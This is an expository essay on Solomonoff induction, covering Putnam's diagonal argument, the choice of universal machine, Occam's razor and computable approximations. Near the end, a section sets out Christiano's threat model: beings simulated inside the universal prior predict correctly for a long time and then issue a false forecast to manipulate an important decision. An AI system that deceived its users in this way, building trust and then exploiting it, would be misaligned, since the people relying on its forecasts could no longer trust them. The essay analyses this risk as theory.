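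The successful rival needs about as much computing time as the original predictor, because it calculates the original forecast and then confidently predicts the opposite. The rival's program is the original predictor's program plus a few lines, so M's total loss on the sequence stays below a constant. The same bound can be used to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, it would have a diagonal sequence with a program of some length k, and it would have to give every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵏ. But the sequence is constructed so that M gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which falls below that minimum when n is large enough.

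For a complicated predictor, the diagonal sequence may be one that nobody would encounter unless an adversary had a copy of the predictor. Putnam's argument does not establish how often a given method will fail in practice. But some failures are not contrived, since a pattern as simple as alternation can cause them.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

Putnam's example of a computable pattern was a sequence in which exactly the prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing inductive methods could establish such a law, and that an adequate reconstruction of those methods must therefore be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously, and that an inductive logic need only learn laws of finite span, in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of observations immediately before it.

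Carnap's restriction does remove the conflict. A deterministic law of finite span produces a sequence that eventually repeats. A program can list all such sequences, and a mixture over the list is computable. The diagonal sequence for that mixture never settles into repetition, so it lies outside what Carnap asked the method to learn. The price is that the method can miss simple patterns like the primes. (The restriction is no help to Laplace's rule, since alternation has a span of one.)

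Putnam also believed that a different method, the hypothetico-deductive one, could satisfy both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually select it and keep using it. The rule for choosing among hypotheses is computable.

If a program supplies the hypotheses for Putnam's hypothetico-deductive method, the whole method is computable and has a diagonal sequence of its own. No program can supply every computable hypothesis, so Putnam had to treat the supply as external to the method. Sterkenburg takes up a question from the philosopher Kevin Kelly and his colleagues, who asked why Carnap's methods should be denied the same help. A Bayesian mixture that gets its hypotheses from outside will also learn the true one if it is among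 them. Putnam's proof applies equally to every method that must supply its own hypotheses, so it gives no reason to prefer the hypothetico-deductive method to a Bayesian one.

### A class that contains its own best member

Solomonoff had met Carnap and adopted his aim of assigning probabilities to continuations of the data. The later version of Solomonoff's theory, which uses Levin's semimeasures, avoids the diagonal argument by weakening the second condition.

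The theory of computation uses a similar step. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a number for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce the list. A program can, however, list all the functions that programs compute if those programs are allowed to run forever on some inputs. The function g is then on the list, say as fₖ. If g(k) had a value, it would have to equal g(k) + 1, which is impossible, so the program for g must run forever on input k, and there is no contradiction.

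Likewise, no computable probability measure dominates all the others, because it would then detect every computable pattern. But the larger class of semimeasures, which may lose probability and need only be approximable from below, has a member, M, that dominates every member. The recipe for a diagonal sequence no longer works as a program because it requires finding a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. Approxim
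ation from below can show that a string's probability exceeds some value, but never that it is at most that value.

If these semimeasures were the only possible prediction methods, M would satisfy a version of both conditions, because it would be one of the methods and would do as well as any other, up to a constant.

### Forecasts are harder to compute than probabilities

Predicting the next bit requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a program that approximates both numbers from below does not approximate their ratio from below. Suppose the programs examined so far contribute 0.010 to M(x) and 0.006 to M(x1), so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.6. If the next program prints x followed by a 0 and adds 0.010 to M(x), the estimate drops to 0.3. If the one after that prints x followed by a 1 and adds 0.020 to both numbers, the estimate rises to 0.65. The estimates converge, but no one can tell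 from them whether the next change will be up or down.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how far each version of M is from being computable:

| Version | Probability of a string | Forecast for the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit computable, but no program can approximate it only from below or only from above |
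| M, normalised | Limit computable, with the same restriction | Limit computable, with the same restriction |
| M without the programs that stop printing, rescaled or not | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |

Leaving out the programs that stop printing, as in the last row, makes the predictor harder to compute, because one has to know which programs print forever. Whether a program halts is limit computable, since one can guess that it will not and change the guess if it does. No such procedure works for printing forever, because any pause in the output might be permanent. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it, so it should at least be limit computable. M and its normalised version meet this requirement.

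Leike and Hutter proved that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable by using the sequence of repeated bits on which M fails without normalisation. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which supposes that a program could approximate the forecasts from below and uses it to build a sequence. The sequence starts with a run of ones. M learns this pattern, so its forecast for another 1 must exceed 1/2 after some number of ones, and the program can find such a point by checking longer and longer runs in parallel. The sequence has a 0 at that point, then more ones until the program finds the next such point, then another 0.

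If the sequence continued with ones forever, M would have to learn this pattern too, so the search always succeeds. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many zeros, and M loses more than one bit on each. M's total loss is therefore infinite, but its loss on any computable sequence must be finite, so the supposed program cannot exist.

This is essentially Putnam's original construction. His second condition was weaker than full computability. It required only that, for any computable pattern and any starting point, one can calculate a number of further confirming observations after which the forecast exceeds 1/2. M would meet that condition if its forecasts were lower semicomputable. (Applied to Laplace's rule, the construction gives 1010… once more.)

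### Diagonal sequences at every level

If every limit-computable predictor counted as a possible method, the class would include M, whose forecasts are limit computable, but M would no longer be the best in it. A computer that can also get the answer to any question about whether an ordinary program halts can calculate every limit-computable forecast to any accuracy. It can therefore follow Putnam's recipe against any limit-computable predictor, and the resulting sequence is itself limit computable. Another predictor in the class therefore predicts that sequence perfectly, while the predictor it was built against loses about a bit per round.

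Restricting the class to predictors with lower semicomputable forecasts doesn't help, because the construction with runs of ones gives, for each such predictor, a computable sequence on which it fails. Stronger computers don't help either. These form a hierarchy, in which each level has answers to the halting problem for computers at the level below. Sterkenburg points out that the two constructions can be repeated at every level, so no level's class of forecasts contains one that is universal for that class.

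M avoids this problem only if the class is defined by the probabilities of whole strings, but a forecaster uses conditional probabilities. Defenders of M therefore have to say in what other sense it is universal.

### If nature is computable

One defence keeps the first condition and gives up the second. Its first premise is Solomonoff's theorem that M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. Its second premise is that a computable measure does generate the data we meet. To support this, Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a program can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following explicit rules. They conclude that the computable measures include essentially every conceivable natural environment. They also cite John von Neumann's boast that if someone described precisely what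 a machine could not do, he could build a machine to do it. They admit that this is not quite correct mathematically, and the halting problem is a counterexample.

Sterkenburg objects that the thesis is about procedures people can follow, but the defence needs a claim about physical processes. The statistician Mark Schervish made this point in 1985, remarking that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions" as statisticians. Perhaps all physical processes are computable, but this is hard to evaluate and is itself an inductive assumption. It is a weak assumption, however, because even a fair coin counts as a computable source, although the sequence it produces is almost certainly not computable.

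Sterkenburg also objects that someone who no longer requires a computable method has little reason to choose M. A mixture over only the computable measures is also reliable for all of them, and its probabilities add up to one. Leike and Hutter's results suggest a partial answer, because a closely related mixture, M without the programs that stop printing, can fail to be even limit computable. But this answer requires a weaker form of computability, and the defence was supposed to require none.

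M can predict some uncomputable sequences well. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence records whether the nth program halts. No program can print the whole infinite sequence, but anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can reconstruct the first million bits by running those programs until that many have stopped, since the others never will. A program that prints these bits needs well under a hundred bits to specify the two numbers, one million and the count of halting programs, plus a constant for the instructions. M's total loss over the million bits is at most about the length of that program.

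Sterkenburg's 2018 doctoral thesis describes a much worse sequence, on which every predictor in a numbered list keeps failing. The construction goes through the list in longer and longer passes, taking predictor 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. At each turn, it chooses a next bit to which the current predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Every predictor gets infinitely many turns and incurs a log loss of at least one bit at each. There are uncountably many such sequences because, as Schervish noted, every second position can be filled with any infinite sequence.

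Conversely, for any numbered list of sequences, there is a predictor whose loss per round goes to zero whenever the true sequence is on the list. It predicts with the first listed sequence that fits the data so far, and becomes more confident the longer that sequence keeps fitting. The computable predictors and the computable sequences can each be numbered, so both results apply. The results are consistent because the sequence that defeats every computable predictor is not computable, and neither is the predictor that learns every computable sequence.

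### If only our methods are computable

The more promising defence makes no assumption about nature. Its premises are that every method we could use is computable, which the Church-Turing thesis supports, and that M's regret relative to any computable predictor stays below a constant on all data. So in every possible world, computable or not, M does about as well as any method we could use.

M's diagonal sequence takes, at each step, a bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M therefore loses at least n bits on the first n observations. M's loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, so every computable predictor must also lose at least n bits minus a constant. The fair-coin predictor loses exactly n bits, so no computable predictor can do much better than guessing on this sequence.

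An uncomputable rival could still predict this sequence perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a bound that also covers such rivals, including those with infinitely long programs. Up to a constant, M's regret is at most the information that the rival's program contains about the data, measured by how many bits M would save with access to that program. A rival with the diagonal sequence written into its program gains at least one bit per round on M because the program contains a matching amount of information about the upcoming data. Ebtekar and colleagues do not consider losing to such a rival a fault, since the rival already has information that M lacks.

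Sterkenburg accepts the inequality and objects to what its defenders infer from it. If the possible methods are the computable ones, M is not among them. Enlarging the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures includes M, but the only apparent reason to identify the possible methods with this class is that it has a universal member. Enlarging it to all limit-computable predictors sounds more natural, but M is not optimal in that class.

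A computer can get ever closer to a limit-computable forecast, but a forecaster has to commit to some approximation before the next observation arrives. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence. Without such a rule, a computer can't produce the forecasts. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth makes the related point that no computable approximation keeps M's long-run behaviour.

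This objection seems decisive against calling M a universal method, since a method is something one can use. But the inequality holds whether or not anyone can run M. No computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant, so M still limits how well such predictors can do.

### A compromise between the conditions

A last defence of M is that, although no predictor meets both of Putnam's conditions, M comes as close as possible, because it detects every computable pattern and its forecasts are only one step away from being computable.

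Sterkenburg replies that one could equally call this a failure to meet either condition, because M is not computable and its universality holds for a wider class than anyone wanted. If the conditions are requirements, no universal prediction method exists. The value of nearly meeting them depends on the purpose. Forecasts that converge at an unknown speed are useless to someone who wants a procedure to run, but may be acceptable to someone who wants a limit to compare procedures with.

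Even for the second purpose, calling M the best compromise requires a measure of how close a predictor comes to meeting the two conditions, and the defence includes no such measure. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, several constructions other than M also give limit-computable predictors that dominate all computable ones and appear to have similar properties. They chose the Solomonoff-Levin version for simplicity.

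## The choice of universal machine and the appeal to simplicity

No computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant, but each universal machine has its own version of M, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Some defenders of Solomonoff induction argue that the choice of machine makes little difference, and others look for a good reason to prefer a particular machine.

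### What the invariance theorem guarantees

If U and V are two universal machines, U can run every program, including an interpreter for V, which is a fixed program that runs any program written for V. If the interpreter is c bits long, every string that has a k-bit program on V has a program of at most k + c bits on U. The same holds in the other direction, with another constant. The Kolmogorov complexities of a string on U and on V therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, a result known as the invariance theorem.

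The theorem carries over to prediction. U's version of M assigns any data at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that V's version does, so its total log loss is at most c bits higher. If c is 1,000, the extra loss over a million observations averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. If a computable measure generates the data, the predictions of both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other.

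Sterkenburg points out that the constant becomes negligible if one fixes two machines and then lets the data grow, but that the difference can be as large as one likes if one fixes the data first and then picks the machines.

Suppose the data are a million zeros. Let V be a machine that reads the first 20 bits of its input. If all 20 are zeros, V runs an ordinary universal machine U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints a million zeros and then ones forever. V is universal because it can run any program for U with 20 zeros added to the front. If the input comes from fair coin tosses, V prints the million zeros followed by ones with probability 1 − 2⁻²⁰. After a million zeros, V's version of M therefore gives a 1 a probability above 0.999999, while U's version gives another zero a probability close to 1.

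If another zero arrives, V's version loses a little over 20 bits at that step and makes the same forecasts as U's version from then on. The invariance theorem requires nothing more. The same construction works for any finite data and any next bit, since V can have any finite string built in. Leike and Hutter (2015) use a general form of it in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They mix a universal mixture with any other hypothesis of the permitted kind, and the result is still universal, however small the original mixture's share.

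Making every program long also spoils the guarantee, since M's error bound on a computable sequence grows with the length of the sequence's shortest program. Leike and Hutter note that if a machine has no programs shorter than m bits, the bound does not rule out m errors in the first m predictions.

Nor do the versions always agree eventually. For any two of them, Sterkenburg reports, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. Such sequences have probability zero under every computable source, so this matters less than the problem with finite data. (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that computable approximations to M can disagree forever even when the source is computable.)

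### Bad priors for predictors and for agents

The most dramatic results about bad choices of universal machine concern agents that act, and they do not carry over to predictors. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal mixture over environments that respond to its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward.

Their main construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture and any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves as the mixture predicts while the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. Suppose the added environment has 100 times the weight of the original mixture, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. As long as the agent does nothing, both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to its observations, so their weights stay at 100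 to 1. Acting then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, even if its expected value under the original mixture alone is 1. If doing nothing is worth more than 0.01 according to the original mixture, the agent will do nothing.

A predictor cannot get stuck in this way, because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, and wrong hypotheses lose weight. An agent observes only the consequences of its own actions, so AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but may never learn that the punishment it avoids is imaginary. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that guesses correctly one time in three, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximises only the next reward, because later punishments then do not affect its choices.

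The choice of machine also undermines the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim uses a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure, but a badly chosen machine for the agent can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine. For prediction, by contrast, the regret bound holds for every choice of machine, and the choice affects only the size of the bound's constant.

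### The argument for Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. If M's success vindicated this advice, the right machine would be the one that measures simplicity correctly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the claim in a strong form, that one can show the best predictions to rest on the shortest description of the data so far. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

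1. M gives more probability to continuations that have shorter programs, so it prefers simplicity.
2. M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for every computable source.
3. Therefore a preference for simplicity leads to good predictions.

Sterkenburg accepts the first premise's description of M, but denies that the preference for shorter programs explains the second premise. The proof of convergence uses only domination, and a mixture dominates every hypothesis to which it gives a positive weight, whether or not shorter programs weigh more. In the example with 19 values, we assumed that the programs for the identity function and the cubic have 20 and 30 bits. If we swap their weights, the mixture still dominates everything it dominated before, so it still converges for every computable source. Its regret bound gets 10 bits worse relative to the identity and 10 bits better relative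 to the cubic.

The weights add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. A defender could argue that some preference for short programs is therefore unavoidable. But the same limit applies to any infinite list of hypotheses, in any order, so it gives no reason to prefer the identity to the cubic.

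Sterkenburg also argues that any prior counts as a preference for short descriptions in some code. In coding theory, a hypothesis with probability p can be given a description of about log₂(1/p) bits. If a prior gives the cubic a weight of 1/2 and the identity a weight of 1/8, some code describes the cubic in one bit and the identity in three. Someone who uses this prior can claim to follow Occam's razor by calling the cubic simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, agree that "simplicity" in this sense covers any possible preference.

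Even the definition of M does not depend on program length. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that the class of predictors stays exactly the same if the machine's input comes from a biased coin instead of a fair one, or from any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, a program of 100 ones has a probability of about 0.00003, while a program of 20 zeros has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Each version of M can therefore also be described in a way that gives some longer programs more weight than shorter ones.

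Sterkenburg first objected to the argument in 2016. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarises that early objection as the claim that the argument reduces to an assumption of effectiveness, which is roughly computability. The argument then shows that a method designed to cover all computable sources works if the source is computable. This is correct, but it does not justify a preference for simplicity to anyone who doesn't already have one.

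The objection succeeds against the argument from convergence, but program length still matters, because the weights set the size of the regret bound and so determine which hypotheses M can learn quickly. Weighting by length keeps the regret small relative to rivals with short programs. This justifies the weighting only if we can explain why the rivals that matter have short programs on a particular machine.

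### Attempts to single out a machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine by having universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more probable. If this process had a stable distribution, the machines that many others simulate easily would have the most weight. Leike and Hutter report that no stable distribution exists.

Another idea is to admit only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and perhaps to require that they also have a short interpreter for the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this moves the choice to the reference machine. The test is also too easy to pass. The machine V that predicted ones after a million zeros can run U's programs with 20 extra bits, and a short program on U can simulate V. Leike and Hutter estimate that the machine behind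 the do-nothing agent can run ordinary programs with about 7 extra bits.

Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice either, because one still has to choose the weights. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture of the predictors for all universal machines is itself the predictor for some universal machine.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that emits it, and a device's prior probability falls exponentially with its volume. This would penalise contrived machines, because a built-in table of useless information takes up space. Solomonoff had also considered an objective machine, but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought any hard problem requires.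 Özkural responds by keeping such information in a separate memory bank and making the probabilities conditional on it.

Özkural admits that physics does not yet fully describe computation at the lowest level, and that solving practical problems this way would be infeasible without the memory bank. A choice of measure also remains, because Özkural defines six other measures, based on energy and action (energy multiplied by time) instead of volume, and these may rank devices differently. Finally, because people discovered the laws of physics by induction, a prior based on those laws may suit someone who already accepts them, but it cannot explain why that person's earlier inductions were reasonable.

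### Starting from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which predictors are accessible to a learner, rather than looking for an absolute measure of simplicity. They take the idea of accessibility from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A learner has reason to worry about doing worse than a method it could have used, but not worse than a clairvoyant method that nobody could have written.

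They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to a piece of information. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, one can write it out, give a compressed file to someone with the right software, or give a short download command to someone with an internet connection. For someone who knows the play by heart, the title is enough. The length depends on everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. More information does not always shorten the instruction. In a library that contains every possible book in no useful order, the directions to *Hamlet* would be as long as the play.

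This gives an answer to the puzzle about the identity and the cubic. With the tools people have, it is easy to write a program that settles on the identity after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. To settle on the cubic that early, a program would need information equivalent to the observations at 8 and 11, which it has not yet seen. The two functions are therefore symmetric in the no-free-lunch count but not given the tools we have. This asymmetry does not make the identity true, and if the cubic is the true function, the learners we can easily write will all tend to get the next case wrong.

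Ebtekar and colleagues give the universal machine U a second input, a read-only tape called an oracle. The tape holds a string q that contains all of the learner's information, such as its stored files and a snapshot of the web. Mq(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when q is on this tape and coin tosses supply the program. Classical Solomonoff induction is the special case in which the tape contains only zeros.

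A rival is a predictor given by a program p, which may be infinitely long and contain any amount of data. Its probability for x is the probability that U prints x when it runs p with coin tosses on the oracle tape. The information that p holds about x beyond q is the number of bits by which the loss on x falls when the learner gets p in addition to q:

I(p : x, given q) = loss of Mq on x − loss of Mpq on x,

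where Mpq has both strings on its oracle tape. Their Theorem 3, which has the information bound from the previous section as a special case, states that, for every p, q and x,

loss of Mq − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x, given q) − I(q : x, given p) + a constant,

and that the bound still holds, with another constant, if one leaves out the second information term. The constants depend only on U. In words, a rival can beat Mq by a large margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

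The proof compares the rival with two further predictors:

1. Let Mp be the predictor that has only the rival's code p on its oracle tape. A fixed instruction can tell U to swap its two inputs, so that it runs p as the program and uses the coin tosses as the oracle. Mp therefore dominates the rival, and its loss is at most a constant higher.
2. So the regret of Mq relative to the rival is at most the loss of Mq minus the loss of Mp, plus that constant.
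3. Now compare both with Mpq. The loss of Mq exceeds the loss of Mpq by I(p : x, given q), by definition. Likewise, the loss of Mp exceeds it by I(q : x, given p), up to a constant for the order of the two strings on the tape. Subtracting gives the theorem.
4. The second information term cannot be below zero by more than a constant, because a program can ignore an extra string. Leaving it out therefore costs at most a constant.

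For example, suppose Mq loses 400 bits on some data, Mp loses 300 and Mpq loses 250. The rival's code contains 150 bits of information that the learner lacks, and the learner has 50 bits that the rival's code lacks, so the rival can beat Mq by at most about 100 bits.

If a 200-bit command can fetch the rival's code from q, the rival gains at most about 200 bits, however long the code is. A rival may also contain an endless supply of random digits. No finite command can specify these, so the usual bound, which depends on program length, would be useless. The new bound stays small because random digits contain almost no information about the data, and a rival can gain much only if it has a lot of that information built in.

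A further theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues limits the prospects of inventing such a rival. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code using q and coin tosses, the expected information in that code about any given data is at most about r bits more than q provides. Their proof also implies that the probability of exceeding this bound by t bits or more is at most about 2⁻ᵗ. Similarly, typing at random could produce next week's lottery numbers, but is very unlikely to. To apply the theorem to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a program could also simulate the designers.

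### What the vantage point leaves to choose

The proposal still requires a choice of U. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner with a better machine can put an interpreter for it on the oracle tape, and then needs only a short pointer to use it. They suggest that people agree on a plain U that keeps the constants in the theorems small. This deals with ordinary differences between programming languages, but it does not rule out the machine V, with its built-in bias towards predicting ones. Since V can run U's programs with 20 extra bits, the constants hardly change, and the theorem holds equally for V. Ruling out V requires the judgement that nobody has any reason to start from it. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a preferred machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, and that seems right here. The advantage of the proposal is that it explicitly traces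 this bias to what the learner can already do.

A learner's predictions also depend on whether past data go on the oracle tape or into the sequence itself. After a run of zeros in the sequence, the learner's probability for a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the run is instead on the oracle tape and the learner starts a new sequence, its probability for an initial 1 stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run is, because it competes with experts whose records begin with the new sequence, and one of them always predicts a 1. Starting afresh gives a separate regret bound for each new sequence, but the bound on the total regret grows with the number of sequences.

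The theorem applies only to log loss. Suppose the predictor must guess 0 or 1 each time and the loss is the number of wrong guesses. Putnam's construction then gives a sequence on which Mq guesses wrong every time. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time on this sequence, though neither rule contains any information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because producing it requires uncomputable information about Mq. They suspect that a bound including this information holds for other losses, but have not proved one.

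### A winner that nobody can use

Sterkenburg's objection to calling M a universal method also applies to Mq. The argument for universality excludes clairvoyant rivals because no learner could use them, but no learner can use Mq either, whatever data q contains from an actual computer's disks.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer that Mq is an ideal for unlimited computation, not a practical algorithm. They accept that speed trades off against data efficiency, and set speed aside to find out how much any method could extract from the available information. They therefore count a predictor as accessible if a short program would find it given unbounded time and memory. They suggest that even Plato, with infinite computation, might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

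As with M, that answer works if Mq is only a limit on what accessible methods can achieve. For example, if Mq would make the same mistake as an image classifier, the mistake is due to the available information and not the classifier's algorithm. But the answer uses the word "accessible" very loosely, and it doesn't help a real learner choose among methods that all fall short of Mq.

The answer does help with one objection from the previous section, that some limit-computable predictors beat M by an unbounded margin on certain data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a rival that must stop refining its forecasts after some number of steps. Stopping makes it an ordinary computable predictor, whose program must include the time limit. Its advantage over Mq is therefore at most the information in its original code plus the bits needed to specify the time limit.

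A few bits can specify an enormous time limit, such as the longest running time of any halting program of a given size. This time grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. Among Turing machines with two symbols and five states, the longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, one known machine halts only after more steps than anyone could write out, even as a tower of exponents. A rival therefore needs an extremely long time to gain even a modest number of bits by waiting, so Mq's failure to be optimal among limit-computable predictors matters little in practice.

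### Simulated worlds inside the prior

Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry about M in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses M to make important decisions. If they controlled the part of their universe that the program outputs as its prediction, they could predict that person's data correctly for a long time and then give a false forecast that served their interests.

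Christiano takes this seriously because the program that simulates these beings could be shorter than the honest program, and so have more weight. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and the place in it where the data appear, which may take many bits. The simulated beings could work out which data streams matter to important decisions, so their program might not need to specify that place.

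The regret bound limits how much harm the manipulators could do, since they lose much of their weight with each confident false forecast. But it does not limit when they do it, and one false forecast at a critical moment might be enough for their purposes.

Which program is shorter also depends on the universal machine, and nobody has calculated the comparison for any realistic one. Putting the learner's information on an oracle tape should shorten the honest program, since the tape may already record where the data come from. But the program that simulates other beings could read the same tape, so this would reduce the honest program's disadvantage without guaranteeing that it is shorter.

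## Approximating a standard that cannot be computed

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for M, "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" although nobody can compute it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. M's regret relative to any computable predictor stays below a constant.
2. Given more time, a program can approximate M ever more closely.
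3. So a practical method predicts better the more closely it approximates M, and we should get as close as our computers allow.

The first two statements are true, but the third does not follow from them. The argument assumes that a close approximation to M performs nearly as well as M, but Young reports that Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis concluded that no computable approximation can have any of M's optimality properties.

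The most direct approximation to M counts only programs of up to L bits and stops each one after s steps. If L is 30, there are about two billion programs, so at most that many of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits get a positive probability. The log loss is infinite on all the others. Mixing in the fair-coin predictor with weight 1/2 makes the loss finite everywhere and adds at most one bit to it where it was already finite. But the mixture is computable, so by the diagonal argument a program can generate a sequence that the mixture predicts no better than guessing. This remains true if L and s grow with the data by some computable rule.

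### How complex a powerful predictor must be

A computable predictor might at least learn all the simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg studied predictors that guess 0 or 1 outright and have unlimited time, memory and data. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. Legg asked whether a simple predictor can learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

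Legg proves that for every n, some computable predictor learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n, and that its complexity is at most n plus a term of order log n. The predictor has a built-in number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k observations, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose first k bits match the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Some other programs print for a while and then stop, which can mislead the predictor early on. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever get that far, and the data have ruled out those that print a different sequence. For n = 100, h takes about 115 bits to write down, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

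A second theorem shows that one cannot do much better. Any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. For any predictor p, the diagonal argument gives a sequence on which every guess of p is wrong. The complexity of this sequence exceeds that of p by at most a constant.
2. If p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, the sequence from step 1 must have a complexity above n.
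3. So the complexity of p is above n minus the constant.

The length this lower bound requires is modest. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, and ordinary software is far longer. Finding the right bits is difficult, because no program can calculate h from n.

Legg's third theorem is that for any consistent formal system able to express these claims, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity at most n. Suppose such a proof exists for some large n. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first that proves this of some predictor, and print that predictor. The program needs to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, so its length is a constant plus a term of order log n. The hypothetical predictor is therefore simple, which contradicts the second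 theorem, by which its complexity must be about n. This argument requires that the system prove no false claims of this kind, which is a slightly stronger condition than consistency. Legg estimates that m is about 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

Legg concludes that no elegant computable theory of prediction can be very general, and that the search for powerful predictors must at some point become experimental. This holds if a predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but the sequences that cause the trouble take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg also proves that a single simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. This predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts using the first one that fits the observations. The bound 2ⁿ can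 be replaced with any computable function, however fast it grows. A simple predictor with a short proof can thus learn every sequence that anyone could feasibly generate. However, it is very slow, and after 100 observations it may need about 2²⁰² steps to make its next guess.

### Approximations that never agree

Neth's dilemma concerns two replies that defenders of Solomonoff induction give to critics. When critics object that M depends on the universal machine, defenders reply that all versions of M converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute M, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first:

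1. Two versions of M converge because each dominates the other, so neither rules out anything that the other considers possible. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that their probabilities for the whole future merge, except on sequences with total probability zero.
2. An approximation that someone can use to make forecasts is a computable probability measure.
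3. By the diagonal argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. These sequences can differ from one approximation to another, so one approximation may give a positive probability to something that another rules out.
5. In that case, by a 2018 result of Nielsen and Stewart, the first approximation gives a positive probability to an outcome in which the same data drive the two towards maximal disagreement.
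6. Computable approximations therefore need not converge, and the choice of machine may matter forever.

For example, Laplace's rule gives the endless sequence 101010… probability zero and never comes to predict it, however long the pattern continues. An equal mixture of Laplace's rule and a predictor that gives this sequence probability 1 gives it a probability of at least 1/2. As more alternating bits are observed, the mixture's probability that they will alternate forever approaches 1.

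A defender could accept only those approximations that agree on what is impossible. These would converge, but they would all rule out certain computable sequences before seeing any data. M was attractive because it assumed nothing about the world beyond computability, and this restriction adds a further assumption.

Another defence treats M as a person's real prior and the approximation as a tool for reporting it, much as a calculator displays π. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have an uncomputable prior, because physical agents can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones. The comparison with π also fails because nobody can tell how far an approximation of M(x) still is from the true value, whereas a calculator's user knows how large the rounding error is.

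Despite the dilemma, approximations can predict well, and any given two may agree. The proof of the regret bound works for every mixture, so a computable mixture keeps its bound relative to all the predictors it contains. If two such mixtures both contain the source of the data, both converge to its probabilities. Computable mixtures lose only the guarantee for predictors they do not contain, but that guarantee made M universal.

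### How close is close enough

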